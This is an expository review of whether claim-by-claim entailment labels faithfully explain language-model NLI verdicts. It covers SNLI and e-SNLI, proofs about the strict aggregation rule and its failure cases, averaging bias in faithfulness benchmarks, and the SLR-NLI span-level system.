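# Claim-by-claim labels as explanations of a language model's entailment judgements

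## What is a claim label, and what is it supposed to explain?

In natural language inference, a system takes one text, the premise, as given and judges a second text, the hypothesis, against it. The system labels the hypothesis "entailment" if it follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. The label for the whole hypothesis is the verdict. Software that checks a summary against its source, or a claim against retrieved evidence, performs a closely related task.

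A hypothesis can assert several things. Many systems therefore split it into atomic claims, short statements that each carry a single piece of information, and give each claim its own entailment, neutral or contradiction label against the premise. Researchers often present these labels as the reason for the system's verdict on the whole hypothesis. Whether they are the reason depends on how the system reached that verdict, which a reader can't tell from the labels.

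### The SNLI dataset

Much of the work on claim labels uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The premises are nearly all photo captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the example true caption in the instructions was "There are animals outdoors". The possible one described puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one described pets sitting on a couch.

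The sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity in SNLI by tying the premise and hypothesis to one photographed scene. A contradiction in SNLI is therefore usually a conflict between two descriptions of the same picture, which is a looser standard than logical impossibility.

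For about a tenth of the pairs, four annotators besides the sentence's writer also chose a label. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of these pairs, and all five matched in 58%, so people do not fully agree even on verdicts. They agreed least on neutral, the label for what a premise leaves open. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement beyond chance was 0.60 for neutral and 0.77 for contradiction.

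### One verdict, six claim labels

*NLI under the Microscope* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2025) includes an SNLI pair that makes a good running example. In the premise, a father and his daughter, dressed in American colors, ride a lawn mower down a street. The hypothesis is "two men cut grass by hand", and the verdict is contradiction. The decomposer, which splits a text into atomic claims, was the language model Llama 3 8B. Srikanth and Rudinger list six claims for this hypothesis, each with a label.

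| Atomic claim | Claim label |
|---|---|
| There are two people. | Entailment |
| There are two people who are men. | Contradiction |
| There are people cutting. | Entailment |
| There are people cutting grass. | Entailment |
| There is a method of cutting grass. | Entailment |
| The method of cutting grass is by hand. | Contradiction |

Someone who sees only the verdict knows that the hypothesis conflicts with the premise, but not where. The labels locate the conflict in the sex of the two people and the way they cut the grass, and indicate no conflict in the rest of the hypothesis.

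The claim labels also reveal a judgement that the verdict had hidden. The premise has a mower going down a street with two people on it in patriotic dress, which sounds more like a parade than yard work. Srikanth and Rudinger take the mention of a lawn mower as enough to entail cutting grass, but a stricter reader would mark the claims about cutting as neutral. The verdict would be contradiction either way, because the usual rule for combining labels requires only one contradicted claim.

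The list does not show which contradiction mattered. When Srikanth and Rudinger describe how a person would reason through the pair, they trace the contradiction to the mismatch between the father and daughter and the two men. They could equally have traced it to the phrase "by hand". Both labels are correct and either would justify the verdict, but a judge who noticed only one of the contradictions, or neither, could have given the same answer.

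Huang (2026) argues in *Atomic-SNLI* that systems that judge whole sentences are black boxes, while combining checks on single claims shows "which part caused the conflict". In one example, the premise describes men in a courtyard, some reading books and others talking, and the hypothesis says they are throwing books and talking outside. The claim "Men are throwing books" receives the contradiction label, and the claims about talking and about the courtyard receive the entailment label.

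The word "caused" here combines two assertions. The first is that the hypothesis and the premise conflict over the throwing of books, which anyone can check by reading the two sentences. The second is that this conflict led the model to answer "contradiction". Reading the sentences can't settle that, because it is an assertion about the model's computation. Huang has some justification for making it, since the system described does reach its verdict by combining the results for the single claims. However, the same list could appear under a verdict produced in another way.

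### Highlighted words in e-SNLI

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a predecessor of claim labels, added human explanations to the SNLI pairs. Annotators saw the premise, the hypothesis and the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, then wrote a sentence explaining it that used at least half of those words. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and an adult walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The annotator explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

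The rules differed by label. Annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, and at least one word in the premise for an entailment. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. The written explanation of an entailment had to cover every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, whereas one good reason was enough for the other two labels. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of about 20% for entailment, against 7% for neutral and 9% for contradiction. The rate for entailment was higher partly because annotators gave one reason when several were needed.

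Highlights mark words without stating how those words relate. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) similarly argues that relations between spans of text are a prerequisite for explaining an inference, but are not yet a fine-grained explanation. A claim label improves on this by attaching a relation to a full statement, but it doesn't identify the relevant words in the premise. An annotator highlighting the lawn mower pair would have had to mark a word in the premise, perhaps "daughter", whereas a contradiction label on the claim about two men doesn't point to any word there.

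A more basic limit of e-SNLI is that its annotators explained a label they were given, so their highlights record why people find that label right. A model whose explanation matches the highlights has picked out the words a person would pick, but it may have reached its own answer in some other way.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for this difference come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both terms and adds utility as a separate quality, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal such as a more accurate decision.

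A list of claim labels can have one of these properties and entirely lack the other, and SNLI suggests how. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network which sees only the hypothesis predicts the right label 67% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. It can do this because certain words are associated with particular labels. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for instance, appear mostly in contradictions. Suppose that a model answered "contradiction" to the lawn mower pair from the wording of the hypothesis alone, then labelled all six claims correctly when given them one by one. The list would be true and convincing, but it would not explain how the model reached its verdict.

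Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it leads the judge to trust the system without justification. They conclude that human opinion of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness, because people who already understood how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

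Measurements show that agreement with human rationales and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) translated e-SNLI and two other datasets into four languages. They had models give a label, copy out the input words that served as evidence, and write an explanation either in the input language or in English. With Qwen2.5-7B on Bengali input, switching the explanation to English raised the overlap between the copied words and human rationales from 0.375 to 0.507. On Hindi input, the same switch made the copied words matter less to the label. Masking them changed the label in 72% of cases when the explanation was in Hindi and in 46% when it was in English. Accuracy hardly changed. The pattern is not universal, since on Chinese input the overlap with human rationales fell too, but it is enough to show that faithfulness can't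 be inferred from agreement with people.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think anyone is unlikely to find a strictly faithful explanation, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes. They ask instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. This approach suits claim labels, because a list of labels may explain a model's verdicts well for two-claim hypotheses and badly for longer ones.

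### Three arrangements that look alike

At least three kinds of system can produce a verdict with six claim labels beneath it. Their output looks the same, but each kind requires different evidence to show that the labels explain the verdict.

In a computed arrangement, a program derives the verdict from the claim labels. Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, built a system that splits the hypothesis into spans of words. In their example, the hypothesis is "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard", and the premise includes the man, the wetsuit and the water but no surfboard. Only the span "carrying a surfboard" is labelled neutral, and a fixed rule turns this into a neutral verdict. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts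 as Atoms*, instead split the premise into facts and test each one against the hypothesis. They argue that such a system is faithful, which other explanations are not guaranteed to be, because the verdict depends entirely on the decisions about individual facts.

The evidence needed here comes mostly from inspecting the system to see whether anything affects the verdict except through the labels. For example, the 2022 system computes a score for the whole sentence during training, but its designers discard that score at test time because it mixes information from all the spans. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want the inspection done, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. The 2022 study also compares the span labels with the e-SNLI highlights, which addresses the separate question of whether the labels are sensible.

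In another arrangement, a model judges the whole hypothesis in one query and each atomic claim in further queries. Srikanth and Rudinger did this with six language models, including GPT-4o, to test the models' consistency; they did not offer the labels as explanations. The claim labels cannot have produced the verdict here, because they were not in the query that returned it. At best, they describe steps that the model also carries out internally when it reads the whole hypothesis.

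That is a hypothesis about the model, and it requires at least that the model's verdict be the one its own claim labels imply. Srikanth and Rudinger call this agreement necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model has understood the situation, and all six models failed to show it in a sizeable minority of cases. Stronger evidence would come from changing the premise. If an edit removes the clash over the two men but leaves the clash over "by hand", the verdict should stay at contradiction, and it should change once a further edit removes that clash too.

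The last possibility is a joint arrangement, in which the model writes the claim labels and the verdict in a single answer. Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026), in *Atomic Visual Entailment*, use it for a version of the task in which the premise is an image. In one prompt, they ask a model to split the hypothesis into claims, label each one, and then "aggregate mechanically" by the usual rule to reach a final label. This resembles the computed arrangement, but the rule is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may not follow. When the model writes the verdict, it has the image, the full hypothesis and its own claim labels, and any of them may determine the verdict.

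The same study shows that the choice of method changes the verdicts. On 17,901 test pairs, judging each claim in isolation and combining the labels by a fixed rule corrected 468 errors of whole-hypothesis judging but introduced 644 new ones. When another prompt gave the model a ready-made list of claims to consider together, accuracy was within 0.3 points of whole-hypothesis judging, but the verdicts differed on 2,367 pairs. Some of these differences may come from the wording of the prompts. Even so, similar accuracy does not make it safe to attach claim labels from one method to a verdict from another.

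The order of the answer also affects whether the verdict can depend on the claim labels. Camburu and colleagues trained one model to predict a label and then generate an explanation for it. They also trained a pair of networks in which the first generated an explanation and the second predicted the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy was 84% for the first design and about 82% for the second. A joint answer that gives the claim labels before the verdict falls between these designs, because the verdict can depend on the labels but doesn't have to.

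Consistency between the labels and verdict in a joint answer is therefore weak evidence that the labels led to the verdict, because a model can write reasons to suit an answer it was going to give anyway. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) require the written reasoning and the answer to take the same position, and also require the reasoning to have an effect. They test for an effect by placing flawed reasoning for a different answer at the start of the model's output and checking whether its further reasoning or its answer changes. Across twelve open reasoning models and seven tasks, 49.7% of outputs failed the combined test, mostly because the reasoning and answer were inconsistent. The tasks ranged from mathematics and code to legal decisions but did not include claim-by-claim inference, so the failure rate may well differ there. The method could easily be applied to the lawn mower answer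 by changing its two contradiction labels to entailment, letting the model continue from that point, and checking whether it still writes "contradiction".

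## When do the labels of the parts settle the label of the whole?

A program that computes a verdict from claim labels needs a rule for combining them, and so does a researcher who compares a model's verdict with the model's own claim labels. Under the usual choice, the strict rule, the verdict is contradiction if any claim is contradicted, and entailment only if every claim is entailed. If this rule can produce a wrong verdict from correct claim labels, then a mismatch between a model's verdict and its claim labels is not always the model's mistake.

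### The rule and its proof

Write P for the premise, H for the hypothesis and a₁, …, aₙ for its atomic claims. The strict rule gives the verdict

- contradiction, if P contradicts at least one claim;
- entailment, if P entails every claim;
- neutral, in all other cases.

Proving anything about the rule requires exact meanings for the three labels. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test suite for negation, uses strict definitions, which can be stated in terms of the situations where the premise P is true. P entails the hypothesis H if H is true in all of them, contradicts H if H is true in none, and is neutral towards H if H is true in some but not all.

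This assumes that P can be true, since an impossible premise would both entail and contradict everything. The system in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) translates both sentences into logical formulae and uses a fourth label, "invalid", for inconsistent cases of this kind.

Now suppose that H is equivalent to the conjunction of its claims, so that H is true in exactly those situations where a₁, …, aₙ are all true. Then P entails H if and only if P entails every claim. If P entails every claim, then all the claims are true wherever P is true, and so is H. Conversely, if P entails H, then H is true wherever P is true, and so is every claim.

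Suppose that P contradicts one claim, aᵢ. Then aᵢ is false wherever P is true. H can't be true unless aᵢ is true, so H is false there as well, and P contradicts H.

The argument about contradiction requires only that H implies aᵢ. Concluding that H is entailed because every claim is entailed requires that the claims together imply H. So a decomposer that leaves out part of H can cause a false entailment, and one that adds a claim H does not imply can cause a false contradiction.

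Huang states the contradiction clause in the direction that the proof supports, from a contradicted claim to a contradicted hypothesis. The proof does not show the reverse, that a contradicted hypothesis must contain a contradicted claim. Srikanth and Rudinger also use the reverse when they check a model's consistency, requiring at least one valid claim to contradict the premise if the verdict is contradiction. The reverse is often true of short captions, but logic does not guarantee it.

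### Claims that are possible separately but not together

In one example, the premise is "exactly one of the two sisters, Ana and Mia, is swimming" and the hypothesis is "both sisters are swimming". The premise allows two situations.

| Situation | "Ana is swimming" | "Mia is swimming" | "Both sisters are swimming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana swims | True | False | False |
| Only Mia swims | False | True | False |

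Each claim is true in one situation and false in the other, so both are neutral. The hypothesis is false in both situations, so the correct verdict is contradiction, but the strict rule returns neutral. The two claims together mean exactly what the hypothesis means, so the error does not come from the split.

Checking the claims in pairs would solve this case but not the general problem. Suppose the premise is that at least one of five sisters stayed on the beach, and the hypothesis is that all five are swimming. Any four of the five claims are consistent with the premise, but all five together contradict it. To find the conflict, the system has to go back to judging the whole hypothesis.

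Feng and Bikakis's system comes close to this because it tests whole formulae. It returns contradiction if the premise formula, the hypothesis formula and the links it has found between their parts can't all be true. It returns entailment if the premise formula, those links and the negation of the hypothesis can't all be true. If the translation captured "exactly one", the system would catch the conflict between the sisters. The explanation would then be in the formulae and their links, and a reader could not recover it from a list of claim labels.

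If the labels are correct and the split is exact, the strict rule can make only one kind of error, which is to return neutral when joint conflict makes the right answer contradiction. This error does not affect the many fact-checking systems that check only whether a source supports a text, because they count both neutral and contradiction as "not supported".

In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang found that combining claim labels gave slightly less accurate verdicts than judging whole sentences, and concluded that the rule would often fail even if a model labelled every claim perfectly. The comparison can't establish this, because the models in it made labelling mistakes. With perfect claim labels, an exact split and the strict meanings of the labels, only joint conflict could make the rule fail.

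### Splits that change the meaning

In practice, splits are often inexact. Suppose the premise is "a man sings while a woman plays guitar" and the hypothesis is "a man plays guitar". A decomposer might split the hypothesis into the claims "there is a man" and "someone plays guitar". The premise entails both, so the strict rule returns entailment, although the only guitarist in the premise is a woman.

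In logical notation, the hypothesis is ∃x (man(x) ∧ plays-guitar(x)), meaning that some individual is a man and plays guitar. The claims amount to ∃x man(x) ∧ ∃y plays-guitar(y). The hypothesis implies the two claims, but they don't imply the hypothesis, because splitting it dropped the requirement that the man and the guitar player be the same person.

This mistake is easy to make because one natural way to split a sentence is to write out its logical form and turn each conjunct into a short statement. Srikanth and Rudinger based their decompositions on such forms. Their claims keep some of the binding through stilted wording, as in "the thing the person is riding on is a sidewalk". They still found cases where splitting disturbed co-reference (the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing), and this led to inconsistent answers.

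Negation can reverse the verdict. The hypothesis "no one is eating outdoors" does not imply "no one is eating", but a decomposer might still split it into "no one is eating" and "no one is outdoors". If the premise is "everyone is eating in the kitchen", it entails the hypothesis but contradicts the first claim, so the strict rule returns contradiction.

The strict rule fails here because it is a rule for conjunctions. Denying "A and B" only asserts that at least one of them is false. Feng and Bikakis illustrate this with "A cute dog chases a cat" and "No cute dog chases a cat". Their translator extracts the same two units from both sentences, "cute dog" and "dog chase cat". It turns the first sentence into the conjunction of these units and the second into the negation of that conjunction. The sentences therefore differ only in how the formula combines the units, which a plain list of claims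 cannot record. Hypotheses built on "or" and "if" raise the same problem.

The strict rule can wrongly return entailment when a decomposition omits a claim. Srikanth and Rudinger checked 50 decompositions by hand and found 49 complete. In the exception, the decomposer produced eight claims for "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city" but omitted "The movie is in the city". A premise in which a man and a woman are going to the city for dinner and then to a movie in the suburbs would entail all eight claims but not the full sentence, so the strict rule would return the wrong label.

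One omission in 50 is a low rate, but the consistency check often relies on the list of claims being complete. In Srikanth and Rudinger's test of 1,000 SNLI pairs, the result of the check depended on this assumption in 26% to 35% of cases, varying by model. The assumption matters when the verdict is contradiction or neutral and none of the listed claims accounts for that verdict. It doesn't matter when the verdict is entailment, because every claim must then be entailed whether or not the list is complete.

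Decomposers also add claims. From the hypothesis "The garbage man sweeps up where the can spilled", Llama 3 8B produced "The thing being swept is up". No sensible premise entails that claim, so the strict rule could not return entailment even if the premise repeated the hypothesis word for word.

### Contradiction and co-reference

So far the labels have had their strictest meanings, but annotators use looser ones. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) set out three possible readings of the label set, each with its own logical properties, and argue that researchers often mischaracterise the task's logic.

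*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) sets out two standards for contradiction. On the strict standard, two sentences contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. De Marneffe et al. prefer a looser standard, on which the two need only be extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" then count as a contradiction, even though each might have sold the other a boat. The two texts must also be about the same event, and compatible noun phrases count as co-referring unless there is clear evidence against it.

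*Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015) expresses the co-reference assumption in logic. For the pair "An ogre does not snore" and "An ogre snores", the method rules out a second ogre by naming the ogre in the premise O and rewriting the hypothesis to be about O too, so the formulae conflict. Many contradictions in SICK, another dataset of sentence pairs, depend on this step.

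The contradictions in the lawn mower example also depend on assuming that the premise and hypothesis describe the same people. A father and daughter riding a mower down a street do not rule out two men cutting grass by hand somewhere else. The claim "There are two people who are men" contradicts the premise only if those two people are the pair on the mower. A judge who sees the whole hypothesis may assume they are, because it also describes two people and grass. The claim alone gives less reason to assume this. If the judge makes the assumption for the hypothesis but not for the claims, the judge will label the hypothesis a contradiction and the claims neutral, even though each reading is sensible.

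Assuming too much co-reference also causes problems. Bowman and colleagues point out that if we assume any two sentences describe the same event, then a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today".

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, show how much SNLI relies on shared reference. In one pair, the premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, but without the assumption that both sentences describe the same road, the label would probably be neutral. They found ambiguous reference in about 47% of 500 SNLI pairs and 46% of 500 pairs from MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text.

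They also built a test of 1,143 pairs, each combining a claim with a sentence from Wikipedia that might be about something else. A model trained on five inference datasets found 92% of the real contradictions, but only 16% of its contradiction labels were correct, compared with 37% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose language model. These figures exaggerate the everyday error rate, because they drew the pairs from cases where another model had predicted entailment or contradiction from the wrong Wikipedia page. The figures still matter for the strict rule, because it lets a single contradicted claim decide the verdict.

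De Marneffe and colleagues explain that a contradiction detector needs to check whether the premise and hypothesis are about the same thing. Otherwise it can mistake unrelated facts for a conflict, as when a premise gives the diameter of Pluto's moon and a hypothesis gives a different diameter for Titan. Entailment needs no such check, because a premise doesn't support a hypothesis about an unrelated event.

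### Entailment as "very likely true"

Annotators often label a hypothesis as entailed when a reader would consider it very likely, even if it doesn't strictly follow. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls settling labels this way "entailment by democracy". It considers this reasonable for studying everyday language, but not as a standard for whether an inference is correct.

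On this reading, small doubts about the claims can add up. Suppose that each of three claims is 90% likely given the premise. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. If they are always true or false together, the probability is 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.7, when no two claims are ever false together, because the three 10% chances of a false claim then add up to a 30% chance that the hypothesis is false.

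If claim aᵢ has probability pᵢ, the probability of the conjunction is at most the smallest pᵢ. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the claims' chances of being false, or zero if that number is negative. So if "entailed" means at least 90% likely, all three claims can meet the standard while the hypothesis falls short. Three equally likely claims guarantee that the hypothesis is at least 90% likely only if each claim is about 97% likely. A hypothesis made up of ten independent claims, each 90% likely, is only 35% likely.

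Two parts of the strict rule still hold after the change. A hypothesis can't be more likely than its least likely claim, so one very unlikely claim still makes the hypothesis very unlikely. For the same reason, if the hypothesis is at least 90% likely, every claim is too. The only part that no longer holds is that a hypothesis is entailed whenever all its claims are.

In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to use a slider to estimate the probability of an SNLI hypothesis given its premise, for 61,597 pairs. In the training data, the average estimate was 0.927 for pairs labelled entailment, 0.425 for neutral and 0.021 for contradiction. A hypothesis made up of three independent claims, each with a probability of 0.927, would be about 80% likely.

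The probabilities vary widely around these averages. Workers put the probability that a boy who hits a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game at 78%, and SNLI labels this pair entailment. They put the probability that a man singing into a microphone is performing a song at 95%, but SNLI labels that pair neutral. No single cut-off for entailment could reproduce both labels, because the neutral pair has the higher probability.

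Uncertainty from neutral claims accumulates too. Five independent claims at the neutral average of 0.425 would make a hypothesis about 1.4% likely, which is below the average for contradiction. But SNLI's annotators seem to have required a contradiction to clash with the premise, not just to be extremely unlikely. If low probability were enough, a hypothesis could become a contradiction just by including enough guesses. For the singing man, workers gave a probability of 0.6% to the hypothesis that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium, yet its label is neutral.

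The neutral label has a further ambiguity. According to *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023), an annotator may choose it because there is no strong reason for either of the other labels, or because there are strong reasons for both. The paper also states that no known dataset has annotators specify which they meant.

Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, argue that neither the three categories nor a scale of probabilities entirely suits the task, and propose labels that separate logical from common-sense inference. That distinction would help here because the entailment clause needs only an exact split for logical inference, whereas doubts about individual claims can accumulate for common-sense inference. Inferences that new evidence can overturn fit the strict rule even less well.

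### Do people follow the strict rule?

Even where the rule is logically correct, people who give one label to a whole text may not apply it. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if its source supports every sentence in it, which is the strict rule with two labels instead of three. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators instead accept a summary when most of it is right, and tested this in *Averaging Bias*.

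Their four benchmarks label only whole summaries, so five open-weight language models (Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and three sizes of Qwen3) judged the individual sentences. Each model gave a sentence a 1 if the source supported it and a 0 if not. The authors then combined each model's ratings in two ways, taking the minimum to implement the strict rule and the mean to give partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

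The test compares how well the two scores correlate with the benchmark labels. If annotators followed the strict rule and a judge made no errors, the minimum would match their labels perfectly and the mean would not. Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum still correlates better than the mean as long as the judge's error rate stays below a threshold that depends on the benchmark. If the mean correlates at least as well, they conclude that the annotators were averaging.

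They also looked for individual mistakes. They called a summary suspicious if its benchmark label was "faithful" but all five judges flagged at least one sentence. They reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries from each benchmark by hand, checking every sentence that all five judges had flagged.

| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean fits better | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
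|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean led the minimum by up to 0.11 on AggreFact-Other and 0.12 on HaluEval. The gaps on AggreFact-CNN were much smaller, and on DiverSumm the minimum did better with two judges. The paper's simulations show that a small gap does not rule out averaging, since with a perfect judge the mean would lead by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even if 60% of the labels came from averaging. But neither score fits the labels closely, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.47.

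The correlations are weaker evidence about how people judge summaries than they first appear. HaluEval treats existing reference summaries as faithful and uses unfaithful versions written by ChatGPT. Its labels therefore don't record anyone's overall judgement of a summary, and the mean's clear lead there can't show how annotators combine their impressions. Some labels in the AggreFact benchmarks also come from a program that marked a summary unfaithful if annotators had found any error in it.

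In a hand-labelled sample of sentences from AggreFact-Other, 54% had to be discarded as unclear or as fragments left by the sentence splitter. Only about 4% of the summaries that could be classified mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and the minimum and mean of the sentence labels differ only in such summaries.

The judges' own errors are also a concern. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from 100 summaries containing 492 sentences, and every estimate, from 10% to 29%, fell below the relevant threshold. They write that the confidence intervals did too, but in their detailed results for AggreFact-CNN, where the threshold is 17.5%, the intervals for all five judges extend to 22% or higher. The proof also assumes that judges are equally likely to err in either direction, but they were instructed to mark a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. Wrongly marking one sentence unfaithful sets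 the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little, so an overcautious judge could produce the same pattern as a lenient annotator.

The manual review gives firmer evidence that positive labels conceal errors. The authors checked the 78 flagged sentences themselves and confirmed 61 as unfaithful. One summary had Barcelona six points clear, but in the source the manager was six games from winning the title. Other confirmed errors were leftover web text, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which an annotator might reasonably ignore. The review does not show whether the original annotators noticed an error and forgave it or never saw it. Only forgiving an error would be averaging in the ordinary sense, since an annotator who overlooks one may still be trying to apply the strict rule.

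Zhang and colleagues repeated the study with atomic claims, making it closer to natural language inference. They took 4,903 sentences from TofuEval and 5,367 from MSumBench, two datasets in which people labelled individual summary sentences. The language model Gemma-3-27B split each sentence into about five claims. The mean fitted the human labels better for all five judges on both datasets, by 0.105 to 0.160 on TofuEval and by 0.029 to 0.099 on MSumBench.

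All five judges flagged at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that people had labelled faithful, and in 9.8% of those in MSumBench. The authors reviewed ten such sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. In one, the summary reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the source said only that "the ayes have it". The authors did not confirm an error in the other 11 sentences, even though all five judges had agreed on the flags.

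The strict rule also becomes more sensitive to a judge's errors as the number of claims grows. If a judge wrongly rejects one supported claim in ten, and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 41% of fully supported five-claim sentences. The authors report no error rate for their judges on single claims, so readers can't separate this effect from leniency in the human labels.

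Human verdicts are an imperfect test of a system that uses the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers routinely rank automatic checkers by their agreement with these verdicts, which can favour a checker that averages. A checker that correctly finds one false claim in a mostly accurate text may score lower for finding it.

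## What is guaranteed when the verdict is computed from the claim labels?

The strongest case for claim labels as faithful explanations comes from the two systems by Stacey and colleagues that compute the verdict from labels. SLR-NLI, from 2022, splits the hypothesis, and FGLR, published in its final form in 2024, splits the premise. Both use classifiers that are tiny by current standards, with at most about 300 million parameters, but the systems' guarantees depend on their design, not their size.

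### How SLR-NLI learns span labels from verdicts

SLR-NLI cuts the hypothesis into spans instead of using a language model to write claims. A parser finds the noun phrases, and the system cuts the text after each one. The hypothesis about the surfer becomes "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". Some meanings depend on several pieces together, so the system also adds every run of two or three neighbouring pieces, such as "a man in a wetsuit". Four pieces therefore produce nine spans: four single pieces, three pairs and two triples.

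BERT, a language model from 2018, then reads the premise together with one span at a time, with the rest of the hypothesis masked. For span i it produces a list of numbers, hᵢ. Two small networks use hᵢ as their input. One detects neutral spans and the other detects contradictions. The score for span i is

ãᵢ = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁hᵢ + b₁) + b₂)

Training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ separately for each detector, and σ keeps the score between 0 and 1. A span counts as neutral or contradictory if the detector for that label scores it above 0.5. The system has no detector for entailment. It applies the strict rule to the spans, so it returns entailment when no span scores above 0.5 on either detector.

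SNLI provides verdicts but no labels for spans, so the detectors have to learn from the verdicts. Stacey and colleagues use the strict rule to work backwards from the verdict to a training target, y, for each detector. The target is 1 if the hypothesis must contain at least one span of the kind that detector looks for, and 0 if it can't contain any.

| Correct verdict | Target for contradiction detector | Target for neutral detector |
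|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1 | None |
| Neutral | 0 | 1 |
| Entailment | 0 | 0 |

The neutral detector gets no target for contradictions because a contradicted hypothesis may or may not contain neutral spans as well.

Training then reduces the sum of two losses, which measure how far the detector is from its target. The span loss is (maxᵢ ãᵢ − y)², so it depends only on the highest score. Every score has to be low when the target y is 0, but a single high score is enough when y is 1.

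The sentence loss uses a second number for each span, Lᵢ, which the network also computes from hᵢ. The system averages the Lᵢ, weighted by the span scores: L = Σ aᵢLᵢ, where aᵢ is ãᵢ divided by the sum of all the scores. The loss is (σ(W₃L + b₃) − y)². Stacey and colleagues found that including this loss improved the span labels, although the system uses only the scores ãᵢ at test time.

Neither loss specifies which span should get the high score. If the neutral detector gives "carrying a surfboard" a score of 0.7 and every other span 0.1, and the target is 1, the span loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The loss would be the same if "in a wetsuit" had the 0.7 instead, even though the premise mentions the wetsuit. The rest of the training data discourages this mistake, because a high neutral score for "in a wetsuit" increases the loss when a premise mentions a wetsuit and entails the whole hypothesis.

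### Accurate verdicts and accurate span labels

SLR-NLI, which derives its verdict from span labels, reached 90.33% accuracy on the SNLI test set, 0.44 points below the 90.77% of a standard BERT classifier that processes the whole hypothesis. Earlier systems that imposed logical rules on SNLI had scored between 81.2% and 87.8%.

Stacey and colleagues also compared the span labels with the words that people had highlighted in e-SNLI. The basic system's labels were 84.75% accurate, and it tended to rely on the longer spans, which locate a problem less precisely. To counter this, they removed all the combined spans from a random 10% of training examples. Span accuracy rose to 87.91% while verdict accuracy stayed at 90.33%, so two versions of the system can have the same verdict accuracy but different label accuracy. Training on the e-SNLI highlights as well raised span accuracy to 88.29% and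 verdict accuracy to 90.49%.

Span accuracy is a fairly lenient measure. For each continuous highlight, it checks whether the spans containing the whole highlight have labels that match the correct verdict, and it ignores all other spans. A system that copied its verdict onto every span would score about 90%, roughly the accuracy of its verdicts, without locating the reason for any verdict. The reported figures show that the labels usually fit the verdict where people found the reason for it, but not how often the system also wrongly flags other parts of the hypothesis.

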